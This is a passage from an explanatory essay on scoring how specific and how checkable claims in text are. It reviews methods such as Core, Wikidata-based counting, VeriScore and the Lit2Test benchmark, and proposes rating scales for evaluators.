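Each claim entails those below it, so Core can keep only one. With equal weights it might keep any of them, but with informativeness weights it keeps the first.

The same rule handles text that claims every option. If a text claims that a coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed both ways, the combined claim entails the other two. Its probability is zero, so it has the highest possible weight and Core selects it. Giving a contradiction the highest weight is useful here because the selected claim is then fact-checked. The combined claim fails that check, and Jiang and colleagues report a factual precision of 0 instead of 50%.

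To test Core, they wrote a few deliberately empty biographies and a few repetitive ones, and had the language model Mistral-7B produce more in the same styles. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. These are the results for Mistral:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
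| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, well above Mistral's normal ones, but only 0.68% with Core. Jiang and colleagues also introduced errors into good biographies and then added empty sentences. Fewer than ten were enough to raise the ordinary FActScore of the corrupted biographies above that of the originals, while the Core version stayed below it.

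The Core figures still measure factual precision, but only for the claims that Core selected. They are strong evidence that Core removes padding, but weaker evidence that the weights rank the remaining claims correctly, which the experiment did not test.

The ranking depends on the probability model and is most sensitive to small probabilities. Reducing a probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 3.3 bits, while reducing it from 51% to 50% adds only 0.03. Chen and colleagues give an example of a large error, in which the premise is that a race car sits in the pits and the second sentence says that the car is going fast. People put the probability of the second sentence at about 3 in 10 million, or 21.7 bits. An early model assigned it 72%, or 0.5 bits, apparently because race cars are usually fast.

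An evaluator could instead ask a chatbot for the probability, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Always Tell Me The Odds* that such estimates tend to be coarse and to favour common numbers. A model that answers "1%" for everything unlikely can't separate the rare from the very rare. Wang and colleagues trained models to spread their answer over many narrow probability bands and took the average. Their best model's rank correlation with human judgments on Chen and colleagues' data was 0.81, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 for two prompted models. An older model of the kind Core uses reached 0.71 on that data but only 0.50 on sentences adapted from step-by-step explanations, where both prompted models exceeded 0.75. An evaluator who wants to use Core's weight on essays should probably replace its probability model.

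### Counting what fits the claim

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count things instead of estimating probabilities. They take a claim about some entity, remove the entity's name, and ask how many entities of the same type fit what remains. If E is the set of all entities of that type and E_c is the set that fits, the information in the claim is:

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

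The paper's example is "Alan Turing was born in London". Wikidata, a large public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so I(c) = 1 − ln(20,313)/ln(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people, which lowers I(c) to about 0.28.

The formula is closely related to inf. It can be rewritten as log(|E|/|E_c|) / log|E|, which is the number of bits in the claim divided by the number needed to single out one entity. The table compares it with the older measures on the same counts:

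| Claim | People who fit | cont | inf (bits) | I(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X was born in England | 135,340 | 0.989 | 6.51 | 0.28 |
| X was born in London | 20,313 | 0.998 | 9.25 | 0.39 |
| Something true of only one person | 1 | Almost 1 | 23.56 | 1 |

With a class this large, England and London both rule out about 99% of people or more, so cont hardly distinguishes them, but the logarithm separates them clearly.

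To produce the counts, a language model first turns each claim into a broad question and a narrow one. "Frida Kahlo was a Mexican painter" becomes "How many people are there?" and "How many people are Mexican painters?" A program called SPINACH then translates both questions into database queries and runs them on Wikidata. The resulting score is easier to check than a probability from a neural network because readers can look at the two counts behind it.

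However, Wikidata is far from complete. It probably doesn't record who left home as a teenager, so a query might find very few such people and make an ordinary claim look highly specific. If the query finds nobody, the formula fails because log|E_c| has no finite value.

To see how much this matters, Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access make its own estimates of both counts for 500 claims. One person did the same for 100 of them. The Wikidata scores correlated at 0.75 with the agent's and 0.80 with the person's. About half were within 0.05 of the person's, and the average error was 0.113.

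An error of 0.113 is almost as large as the difference between "born in London" and "born in England", and means the count of people is off by a factor of about six. Counts from Wikidata therefore seem adequate for comparing long texts, where errors in both directions partly cancel out, but not for ranking two similar claims. The agent and the person agreed almost perfectly (0.9998), so searching the web for the counts may be better than relying on one database. This evidence is limited, though, because there was only one human annotator.

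Goren and colleagues developed the measure to evaluate Selective Abstraction, a form of backoff (replacing a claim with a less specific one that is easier to support). A model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives a confidence level for each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions, such as replacing a day with a month and then a year. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer.

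In one biography of the film director George Cukor, raising the confidence threshold reduced the share of unsupported claims but also removed information. In the original, 69.8% of the claims lacked support. A threshold of 75 lowered that to 38.2% and kept 68.2% of the information. A threshold of 98 lowered it to 16.7% but kept only 17.9% of the information, and replaced Cukor's exact date of birth with "the 1890s".

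Goren and colleagues tested five models on two sets of questions and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. Making uncertain claims vaguer reduced the area under this curve, compared with deleting them, by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions about other subjects. For the same amount of information kept, the vaguer answers usually contained fewer unsupported claims.

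### Rating claims directly

Neither method works well for a claim such as "strong relationships can often make a difference". H would need to describe what everyone knows about relationships, and no database lists the things that make a difference. A direct rating avoids both problems, and a person can start using one immediately. But the numbers have no natural unit, so a claim rated 4 cannot be read as ruling out twice as much as a claim rated 2.

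To score a claim, the rater identifies the question it answers, thinks of the answers an informed person might seriously give, and estimates how many of them would be wrong if the claim were true. This works better than asking only "How specific is this?", which leaves the rater to decide what counts as specific. The examples below all answer the question "What does exercise do for people with insomnia?" They illustrate the scale and need not be true.

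| Score | Serious answers ruled out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or almost none | Exercise can make some difference to how a person with insomnia sleeps. |
| 2 | A minority | Exercise can help some people with insomnia sleep better. |
| 3 | About half | Some form of exercise helps most people with insomnia sleep better. |
| 4 | Most | A daily 30-minute walk helps most people with insomnia fall asleep sooner within two months. |
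| 5 | Nearly all | A daily 30-minute walk helps most people with insomnia fall asleep 10 to 15 minutes sooner within two months. |

A claim must not score lower than anything it entails. Each example from 2 to 5 entails the one before it, so the examples can be used to test whether the evaluator follows this rule. A language model can supply more examples. Goren and colleagues checked by hand 582 steps in their series of increasingly vague claims, and in 96.2% of them the new claim was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

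On this scale, the career advice from the previous section scores lower than its details might suggest. "Strong relationships [at work] can often make a difference [to success in a new job]" scores 1. "Success in a new job comes from balancing confidence with humility" scores 2 if "comes from" means "is helped by", and higher if it means "requires". The evaluator should use the weakest reasonable reading and note the ambiguity.

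The third claim was that asking your manager in the first week which two results matter most by day 90 [leads to a better first review]. It scores about 3 because it rules out the views that asking makes no difference or does harm. The first week, the two results and day 90 make the advice specific but don't narrow down how much better the review will be, so they matter more when scoring concreteness. If the evaluator had filled in the vaguer outcome "[helps a new employee succeed]", the score would be closer to 2.

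Other researchers have given the judge something narrower to look for. For answers about natural hazards, *SCORE* (2026) has a language model extract each mention of a hazard type, location, timeline or intensity from the claims. These categories suit floods and wildfires, but they would miss a precise claim about why a flood happened. The rating also requires the knowledge base to support the details, so it combines specificity with accuracy. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge arguments about values. An argument's score is the length of the longest chain from its main thesis to its most detailed supporting point. This measures how far an argument develops an idea, but a long chain of vague points would also score well.

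Judges may also give longer claims higher scores. "Relationships of many different kinds can often make a real difference in a wide range of situations" is longer than "The shop closed on 3 May" but rules out much less. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which estimates how specific instructions to chatbots are, uses their length as a baseline because earlier work found it hard to beat. An evaluator should therefore check that the scores still distinguish between claims of about the same length.

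Asking a model to do the arithmetic is a mistake. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven low-cost models to count the names, dates, amounts and other specific items in company earnings calls and divide by the number of words. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.23. The models' median item counts ranged from 12 to 100, and their word totals ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Using the real word counts raised the correlation to 0.47. It is safer to have the model mark the items and let ordinary software count and divide.

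### The reference class changes the score

"X was born in London" has an I(c) of 0.39 if the reference class is everyone in Wikidata. If the reader already knows that X was born in England, the class shrinks to 135,340 people and the score falls to 0.16, although the claim is the same. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Anything belongs to many classes, and the claim doesn't determine which one to use.

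One traditional answer is to use the narrowest class for which there are data. *Representing and Reasoning With Probabilistic Knowledge* (2013) describes a logic that follows this rule when it turns frequencies into degrees of belief about a single case. The rule is good for prediction, since a doctor should use figures for patients similar to the one being treated. But it fails as a way to measure specificity, because an evaluator can keep narrowing the class until the claim rules out nothing. For example, "X was born in London" scores zero if the class is people born in London.

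A better choice is to include every possibility the person asking had left open. Someone who asks for a biography of George Cukor knows little more than his name, so the class is all people. Someone who asks which part of London Cukor's agent lived in already knows the agent lived in London, so the class is only the parts of London. If there is no question, the evaluator can describe a typical reader in a sentence or two and use that description for every text in the comparison.

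Core has the same problem, but the list H makes the choice visible. If the evaluator adds "X is a film director" to the list, the weight of "X has directed films" drops to nearly zero. Two evaluators who disagree about a score can compare their lists to find the reason.

Selective Abstraction's formula divides by log|E|, which hides how the choice of class affects the number of bits a claim carries. "The coin landed heads" singles out one of two outcomes and carries 1 bit, while a claim that singles out one person among 12 million carries 23.56 bits, but both score I(c) = 1. An evaluator who uses I(c) should therefore also report the size of the class.

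### Counting treats rare and common cases alike

Suppose someone says that a business meeting will be on a weekday. If all seven days are equally likely, the claim rules out two of them and carries 0.49 bits. But if 98% of business meetings are on weekdays, it carries only 0.03 bits, because almost everyone would have assumed it. Treating the days as equally likely understates the information in "The meeting is on Sunday", which carries 2.81 bits under that assumption but 6.64 if only 1% of business meetings are on Sundays.

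Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their formula simplifies by treating all the entities in a set as equally likely, and that this has known limitations. They accept the simplification because the evaluator then needs to know only the size of each set, not how likely each member is. This is a fair argument when reliable frequencies are unavailable, but an evaluator who has them should use them, because a claim that rules out only unlikely possibilities tells a reader very little.

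Core's weight takes likelihood into account, but it can make the opposite mistake and treat a well-known fact as uninformative. Counting gives "Paris is the capital of France" the top score of 1, because only one city fits. A model that has learned the fact may assign it a probability near 1, even if the list H contains nothing about it, and Core's weight would then be near zero. Counting gives the better score, because the claim rules out every other city for a reader who doesn't know the answer. A probability used to measure specificity should depend on the reader's knowledge and exclude facts the model has learned.

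### Causal and general claims

It is unclear what an evaluator should count when scoring "The shop closed because the rent rose". Under Selective Abstraction's procedure, the evaluator would count how many shops closed because their rent rose. But that compares this shop with others, while the claim is about which explanation is correct for this one.

The evaluator could instead list rival explanations: the owner retired, sales fell, the building became unsafe, or the landlord wanted the space back. If the claim means that rent was the only cause, it rules out four of the five explanations. If it means that rent was one of several causes, it rules out much less. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list. Splitting "sales fell" into "a competitor opened" and "the street got quieter" raises the score without changing the claim, the kind of arbitrary choice Popper warned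 about.

Sampling can make the list less arbitrary. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) treat a claim as a limit on which possible worlds could be the real one, so a vaguer claim allows more of them. Since nobody can list every possible world, they ask a language model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. The claim that the performer Pepi Litman was born in Kiev covers one group, while the vaguer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" covers more.

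An evaluator could ask a model 100 times why the shop closed. If 40 answers give the rent as the cause and the other 60 each give a different sole cause, the claim that the rent was the cause rules out 60 answers and carries 1.32 bits. But the samples reflect the model's own probabilities. If it gives a fact a probability of 1, all 100 answers will agree and a claim that states the fact will seem to rule out nothing. The evaluator should therefore give the model only the information that a typical reader would have, and use a question that it can't answer from its training data.

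Adding a detail to a general claim can make it rule out less, as when Popper restricted the claim about heavenly bodies to planets. "All ravens in Norway are black" has one more detail than "All ravens are black" but permits white ravens in Sweden. A detail makes a general claim less specific if it limits where the claim applies, and more specific if it describes what happens there. For example, "All ravens are black and weigh less than three kilograms" rules out more than "All ravens are black."

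A person or an LLM judge can easily reward detail that makes a claim rule out less as well as detail that makes it rule out more. The instructions should include a pair of examples, such as "All ravens are black" and "All ravens in Norway are black". The first entails the second, so a judge who gives the second a higher score has made an error. Checking for entailment in this way will catch many of these mistakes. For most causal and general claims in essays, a direct rating with these checks is more practical than counting.

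### Undefined scores and zero scores

A claim scores zero when the evaluator understands it and knows that it rules out nothing, as with "It will rain tomorrow or it won't". The specificity of "Leadership is the music between decisions" is undefined rather than zero. Without more context, nobody can say which situations would make it true and which would make it false, so the evaluator has no set of situations to count and no probability to estimate.

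The evaluator can separate the two by asking what would make the sentence true and what would make it false. Anything would make the rain sentence true, and nothing would make it false. For the leadership sentence, neither question has a clear answer, or several people give unrelated answers.

Two other cases also need their own labels:

| Case | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| True whatever happens | It will rain tomorrow or it won't. | 0 (or 1 on the five-point scale) |
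| True in no possible case | The meeting is on Tuesday and not on Tuesday. | Inconsistent |
| No determinable meaning | Leadership is the music between decisions. | Undefined |
| Clear meaning, but no usable data | X left home as a teenager. | Missing |

When a score is missing because of a problem with the evaluator's data, a direct rating can usually replace it, but an undefined score results from a problem with the sentence itself.

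Automatic systems often assign a number even when a reply makes no claim to score. A prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tells a model to rate its confidence in each statement from 0 to 1, and to give 1.0 to replies such as "I don't know" because they are not false. This rule is reasonable for filtering out errors, but in a specificity score it would give the highest marks to the sentences that say the least.

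A default of zero also causes problems. In another test, Boustanifar and Mansouri asked for a political-risk score and told the models to return 0.00 if a call contained no explicit reference to political risk. Two of the seven models gave exactly 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five found some risk in 12% to 42% of them. For a call in which managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs, one model gave 0.75 and another gave 0.00, even though the second model's written explanation mentioned the tariffs. A score of 0.00 could therefore mean either that a model had found nothing relevant or that it had found something and judged it harmless.

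The way an undefined claim is scored can change a text's average. Suppose three claims score 4 on the five-point scale and a fourth is undefined. Entering 0 for the fourth gives an average of 3, and entering 5 gives 4.25. Leaving it out gives 4, which is accurate for the three claims that have a score. An evaluator who leaves it out should also report that a quarter of the claims had no determinable meaning, because otherwise a writer could raise the average by making weak claims unintelligible.

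## Scoring whether a claim could be checked

Some claims, like the one about Caesar's sneezes, are specific and falsifiable but impossible to check today. Calling a claim "unverifiable" hides the reason it is hard to check, so an evaluator should ask about three things separately:

- **Falsifiability:** would any possible observation count against the claim?
- **Access:** could someone make that observation with the instruments and records available today?
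- **Cost:** how much time, money and expertise would it take, and when would the answer arrive?

The answers can then go into one graded scale, shown here with claims about the Larkfield public library:

| Score | What checking would take | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No observation would count against the claim. | The library could play a role in the town's future. |
| 2 | An observation would count against it, but nobody can make that observation. | The library's first visitor stayed for exactly 40 minutes. |
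| 3 | Someone would need to do new research or wait more than a year. | Opening on Sundays would raise children's reading scores within three years. |
| 4 | Someone with the right skills or access could find out within a few weeks. | The library lent more novels in 1990 than in 2000. |
| 5 | Anyone could find out within an hour from free sources. | The library is open on Saturdays. |

The time limits are arbitrary, but they need to be the same for every text in a comparison. The evaluator should also record the date of scoring, because archives can be destroyed or put online later. The three separate answers are worth keeping next to the score because they show the reason for it. For example, a claim about the town's population in 2060 scores 3 because of the wait, although checking it then will take a minute.

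### Access and cost in practice

Some questions in forecasting contests are clear but still bad because the answer can't be found. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 questions about events in late 2025. One agent rated whether each question was ambiguous, and another rated whether an agent with web access could find the answer. They kept only questions with top marks on both ratings and on overall quality, then removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

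A human expert then reviewed 100 of these and found three that had passed the ambiguity check but had no valid answer because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions fail in this way, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

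The AI agents that looked up the answers were too optimistic about which sources they could access. The three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro would have kept all 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. An LLM judge that scores checkability should therefore have to open the source and find the relevant entry, since a plausible source may not contain it.

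The expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Claims in ordinary text probably take longer, because these questions had already passed a filter for being easy to resolve.

### Missing deadlines and probabilities

A prediction with no deadline is very hard to refute. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that people often defend failed predictions by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Someone who predicts that "house prices in Larkfield will fall" can use either defence, but someone who predicts that "the average house price in Larkfield will be at least 5% lower in December 2027 than in December 2026" can't.

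A deadline can also be too far away to help. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* points out that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and the answers may come too late.

Words such as "might" make a prediction hard to check. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. Someone who predicts that a bridge might close can therefore claim to have been right whether or not it closes.

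Stating a probability makes a claim's meaning precise but makes the claim harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, and only a long record can count against it. If it rains on 60% of the days when the forecaster says 70%, it would take roughly 80 to 100 such forecasts for the gap to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. An evaluator should score a probability claim on whether such a record exists or could be collected.

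### What VeriScore counts as verifiable

VeriScore was an early attempt to keep uncheckable content out of accuracy scores. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed it because FActScore and the later method SAFE treated every claim as verifiable. SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

VeriScore defines verifiable claims as those that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as times and places, that help identify things in the real world. A language model extracts these claims sentence by sentence, using the surrounding sentences to fill in names and skipping advice, fiction and subjective opinions. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it.

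Song and colleagues tested the filter on 120 texts from eight sources, including Wikipedia, online forums and short stories. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and all three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. This is strong evidence that VeriScore's filter works better than extracting everything. To save time and money, the test left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims, so the result is weaker evidence against SAFE as a whole.

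The amount of verifiable content also varied with the type of text, as it should. GPT-4 averaged 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 1.71 in simple explanations for lay readers and 0.03 in short stories.

However, the definition covers falsifiability better than it covers access to evidence or the effort of checking. Annotators compared 320 of the extracted claims with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A historian might be able to check this, but the search snippets were not enough. Another was that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape", which grammatically describes a state but has no agreed measure.

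VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category, so a low score can mean that a text is wrong or that its claims are hard to look up. Its definition of a verifiable claim also excludes personal claims for the wrong reason. "My grandpa assembled a TV" is falsifiable, but a stranger lacks the access needed to check it. General laws such as "energy is conserved in every process" also fit the definition awkwardly because they aren't about a single event. Song and colleagues call the definition a working one.

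The VeriScore paper compared 16 models on six kinds of task and found that doing well on one did not necessarily predict doing well on another. GPT-4o had the best average and scored 56.7 on biographies, compared with 30.0 for the small model Mistral-7B. But on a set of questions that users had asked ChatGPT, Mistral-7B had the highest score, at 54.8, and GPT-4o scored 51.5. These models are now old, and the measure also rewards longer answers, but an evaluator who tests a model only on biographies still can't assume that its advice will be equally reliable.

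### When annotators disagree about what is worth checking

People also disagree about which claims can be checked. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) mainly found that language models given extra training on scientific papers were less reliable overall than ordinary ones. In the same study, ten volunteers with degrees in the relevant fields judged 958 claims from two chatbots, with two volunteers per claim. Each volunteer first decided whether the claim was "scientifically check-worthy" and, if so, whether the reference material supported it.

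They agreed about check-worthiness on 77% of the claims, but two people will often agree by chance if most claims get the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was only 0.29, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement.

| Field | Claims | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 191 | 86% | 0.43 |
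| Life sciences | 199 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Engineering | 200 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 187 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Arts and humanities | 181 | 76% | 0.17 |
| All | 958 | 77% | 0.29 |

The annotators usually agreed about claims that clearly could or clearly couldn't be checked. Both accepted "Exosomes can carry genetic material", and both rejected "Staff in hospitals are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care" as too vague. They also rejected a claim that one type of image-recognition model is "more accurate", because it left out what the model was being compared with.

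Abu Ahmad and colleagues found three common sources of disagreement:

- **Scope.** "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants" might be testable for a particular implant and a particular alternative, but it names neither.
- **The meaning of a term.** For "Climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict", one annotator took "conflict" to include any kind of conflict, while the other found the claim too vague.
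- **What counts as science.** "Cynosarges contributed to the athletic landscape of ancient Athens" is about a public gymnasium. One annotator considered it a verifiable historical fact, and the other doubted that it was a scientific claim at all.

The disagreement about Cynosarges arose because "scientifically check-worthy" combines a claim's subject with its testability, and "worthy" may also suggest that the claim has to be important. Whether anyone could check the claim had little to do with it. Asking separately about falsifiability, access and cost should remove this kind of disagreement. It won't settle what "superior" means, but a low falsifiability score would at least record the problem.

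### Writing down the falsifying observation

Before giving a score, the evaluator can write one sentence that describes an observation that would count against the claim. This is Popper's idea of a potential falsifier turned into a practical step. A good sentence meets three conditions:

1. It names what someone would look at, and where and when. "The opposite turns out to be true" doesn't count.
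2. A person who believes the claim would have to accept that the observation counts against it.
3. The evaluator writes it before looking up whether the claim is true.

If the evaluator can't write such a sentence after an honest attempt, the claim scores 1. Otherwise, the sentence makes it much easier to judge access and cost, because it describes exactly what someone would have to observe. Here is how the test works on the three claims from the earlier career advice:

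| Claim | Falsifying observation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong relationships [at work] can often make a difference [to success in a new job]. | None. A defender could always point to other workplaces or another kind of difference. | 1 |
| Success in a new job comes from balancing confidence with humility. | New employees with a good balance do no better than the rest, but nobody has agreed how to measure the balance. | 2 |
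| Asking one's manager in the first week of a new job which two results matter most by day 90 [leads to a better first review]. | In a large trial, new employees told to ask this question get no better first reviews than those who are not. | 3 |

Even the most definite piece of advice scores only 3, because testing it requires new research. This is common with advice, and a low score for this reason doesn't mean the advice is empty.

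Writing down the observation also keeps the evaluator from judging a different claim. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes a forecasting question about whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. A forecaster who had first written "the laboratory reports find no polonium" would have been less likely to confuse the two questions.

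### Lit2Test

Lit2Test, a benchmark released in August 2026, requires the writer to state what observation would prove a claim false. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea from Registered Reports, in which scientists state before collecting data which results would support their hypothesis and which would refute it.

They assembled 200 groups of four machine-learning papers, 800 papers in total. The papers in each group shared a topic but left a question open. A language model had to read the summaries and propose one small experiment by filling in six fields. The examples below are simplified illustrations based on a group about answering questions from long documents.

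| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | One paper credits careful reasoning over retrieved passages, while another suggests that retrieving more text is enough. |
| Hypothesis | Selecting evidence before answering reduces unsupported claims, even when both methods retrieve the same amount of text. |
| Minimal test | Run both methods on one public dataset with equal amounts of retrieved text. |
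| Decisive metric | The share of unsupported claims in the answers. |
| Supporting result | The share is clearly lower when the model selects evidence first. |
| Falsifying result | The share is the same or higher when the model selects evidence first. |

Four models each wrote one proposal for every group, which made six pairs of proposals per group and 1,200 in all. A fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair twice with the proposals' authorship hidden. The proposals appeared in reverse order the second time, because LLM judges often favour one position. The judge picked the same winner both times in 950 pairs, and Wang and colleagues left the other 250 out of the ranking.

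GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The order stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs, and a second judge from another model family produced the same ranking. If all 250 inconsistent pairs had gone to the lower-ranked model, the top two models would have swapped places, as would the bottom two, but the top two would still have beaten the bottom two.

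Three computer science students also compared 90 of the pairs. In 39 cases, the judge was consistent and a clear majority of the students picked a winner, and that majority agreed with the judge in 34 of them. But the students often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.24. The ranking of models is therefore better supported than the verdict on any single pair.

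### Why falsifiability rarely decided the winner

Wang and colleagues tested what separated the proposals by having the judge score 90 pairs, each in both orders, on five qualities. The two proposals tied on falsifiability in 147 of the 180 judgments. One proposal did better on it in the other 33, and it was the sole deciding quality in only one. The proposals were best distinguished by how small and feasible the experiment was.

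To test whether the judge had ignored falsifiability, Wang and colleagues deliberately damaged some proposals. In 20 cases, they put an obvious defect into the part that made the proposal falsifiable and left the rest unchanged. The judge preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons, and the falsifiability score fell by an average of 1.95 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Obvious damage to the decisive metric or to the proposal's grounding in the papers had similar effects.

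They then tried subtler defects of the kind a real writer might introduce. Because the judge might simply dislike edited text, they also made sham edits, which reworded the same field without making it worse. Their measure was:

adjusted preference = P(undamaged version wins against subtle defect) − P(undamaged version wins against sham edit)

All 40 comparisons with sham edits on falsifiability were ties, so rewording alone had no effect. The adjusted preference for falsifiability was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.65), compared with 0.78 for the decisive metric. The judge therefore responded to real damage, but it did not prefer the undamaged version in almost half of the comparisons with subtle defects. Subtle defects were also hard to construct, as two automated checkers agreed only 66% of the time on which quality an edit had damaged.

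Wang and colleagues conclude that falsifiability works as a minimum standard, which nearly all of the models' proposals met. This fits with the large effect of obvious damage and with the students' falsifiability scores, which didn't separate winners from losers either. But the results for subtle defects suggest that the judge may have missed differences in some of the 147 ties.

### Falsifiability or compliance?

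The Lit2Test prompt told every model to fill in a falsifying result, so the ties might show only that the models can follow instructions. The judge's response to damaged proposals suggests that nonsense in that field would lose marks, so the models probably couldn't have tied by writing just anything there.

Another test further supports the objection. Wang and colleagues compared proposals that stated the falsifying result with otherwise identical proposals that left it out, and the judge showed no systematic preference for the complete version. Omitting the falsifying result therefore did little or no harm to a proposal, although including a bad one did a lot.

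This may be reasonable. If a hypothesis predicts fewer unsupported claims and the proposal names the measurement, a reader can work out that an equal or higher number would refute it. The proposal is then falsifiable without the extra field, which only makes the commitment easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the field as a constraint that makes proposals easier to audit. But the result would be the same if the judge had missed the gap.

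An evaluator can check whether a hypothesis is falsifiable on its own by hiding the field that states what would refute it. A second person or model reads only the hypothesis and the test, then writes down what would refute the hypothesis. If the answer matches the hidden field, the hypothesis itself was falsifiable. If the second reader can't find an answer, the field either added a commitment that the hypothesis lacked or contained only filler.

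Requiring models to state a falsifying result can make them harder to compare, because it can bring all of them up to the same minimum and hide how they normally write. To measure the falsifiability of ordinary essays or advice, an evaluator should ask for the text without mentioning falsifiability, then write the falsifying observations separately. Requiring a falsifying result makes more sense when the goal is to improve a model's proposals.

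### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters use a related test, which Ronald Howard called the clarity test, to find out whether a claim is clear enough to check. It comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". Forecasters imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future, but has no opinions. The claim passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what it means.

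In an example from *Decision Flexibility* (2013), the clairvoyant can tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but not whether to bet on horses instead, because that would be advice.

"The town centre will be livelier next year" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "livelier" means. "More people will pass the library's front door in May 2027 than in May 2026" passes. The claim about the library's first visitor also passes, because a clairvoyant doesn't need records. The test therefore separates unclear meaning from problems of access and cost.

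A claim can pass the clairvoyance test without being falsifiable. The clairvoyant could confirm that it will either rain tomorrow or not, but that claim is true whatever the weather. The clairvoyant could also say whether a white raven exists somewhere in the universe, but no observation could refute the claim that one does. An evaluator should use the clairvoyance test to detect unclear wording, and try to write down a falsifying observation to detect claims that no observation could refute.

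Claims that can be checked may also be less interesting. Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but a forecasting contest can only settle narrower questions. He proposes asking a group of these, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash around disputed islands and how much China will spend on defence, so that each answer shifts the larger debate a little.

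The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several such events might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, but said that they change the probabilities. An evaluator therefore shouldn't replace a vague claim with a list of precise ones and credit the author for them. If the author supplied the list, each item gets its own score, and the broad claim keeps its low score.

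### Labelling value judgments and definitions

The clairvoyant couldn't say whether the old station is beautiful, because that depends on taste as well as facts. Giving such a claim a 1 would group it with "The library could play a role in the town's future", which is worded as a factual claim but rules out nothing. It is better to label the claim as partly a matter of taste, leave its checkability score blank, and report the share of the text's claims with that label.

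Definitions need the same care. In the check-worthiness study, both annotators accepted "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" as a claim worth checking. But materials scientists use "micropore" as the name for a pore of that size, so measuring pores could never refute the claim, because a larger pore would not be a micropore. Someone could still check whether scientists use the word that way.

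| Type | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgment | The station is beautiful. | Label it and leave the score blank. |
| Report of a value judgment | Most residents find the station beautiful. | Score it, since a survey could show otherwise. |
| Value judgment with a stated standard | This is the best of the five phones for battery life. | Score it as a claim about battery life. |
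| Author's own definition | In this essay, "small town" means one with fewer than 10,000 people. | Label it and leave the score blank. |
| Report of how people use a word | Materials scientists call pores under 2 nanometres "micropores". | Score it, since textbooks could show otherwise. |

Mathematical claims need a separate label too, because a proof settles them rather than an observation, and a computer can sometimes check the proof.

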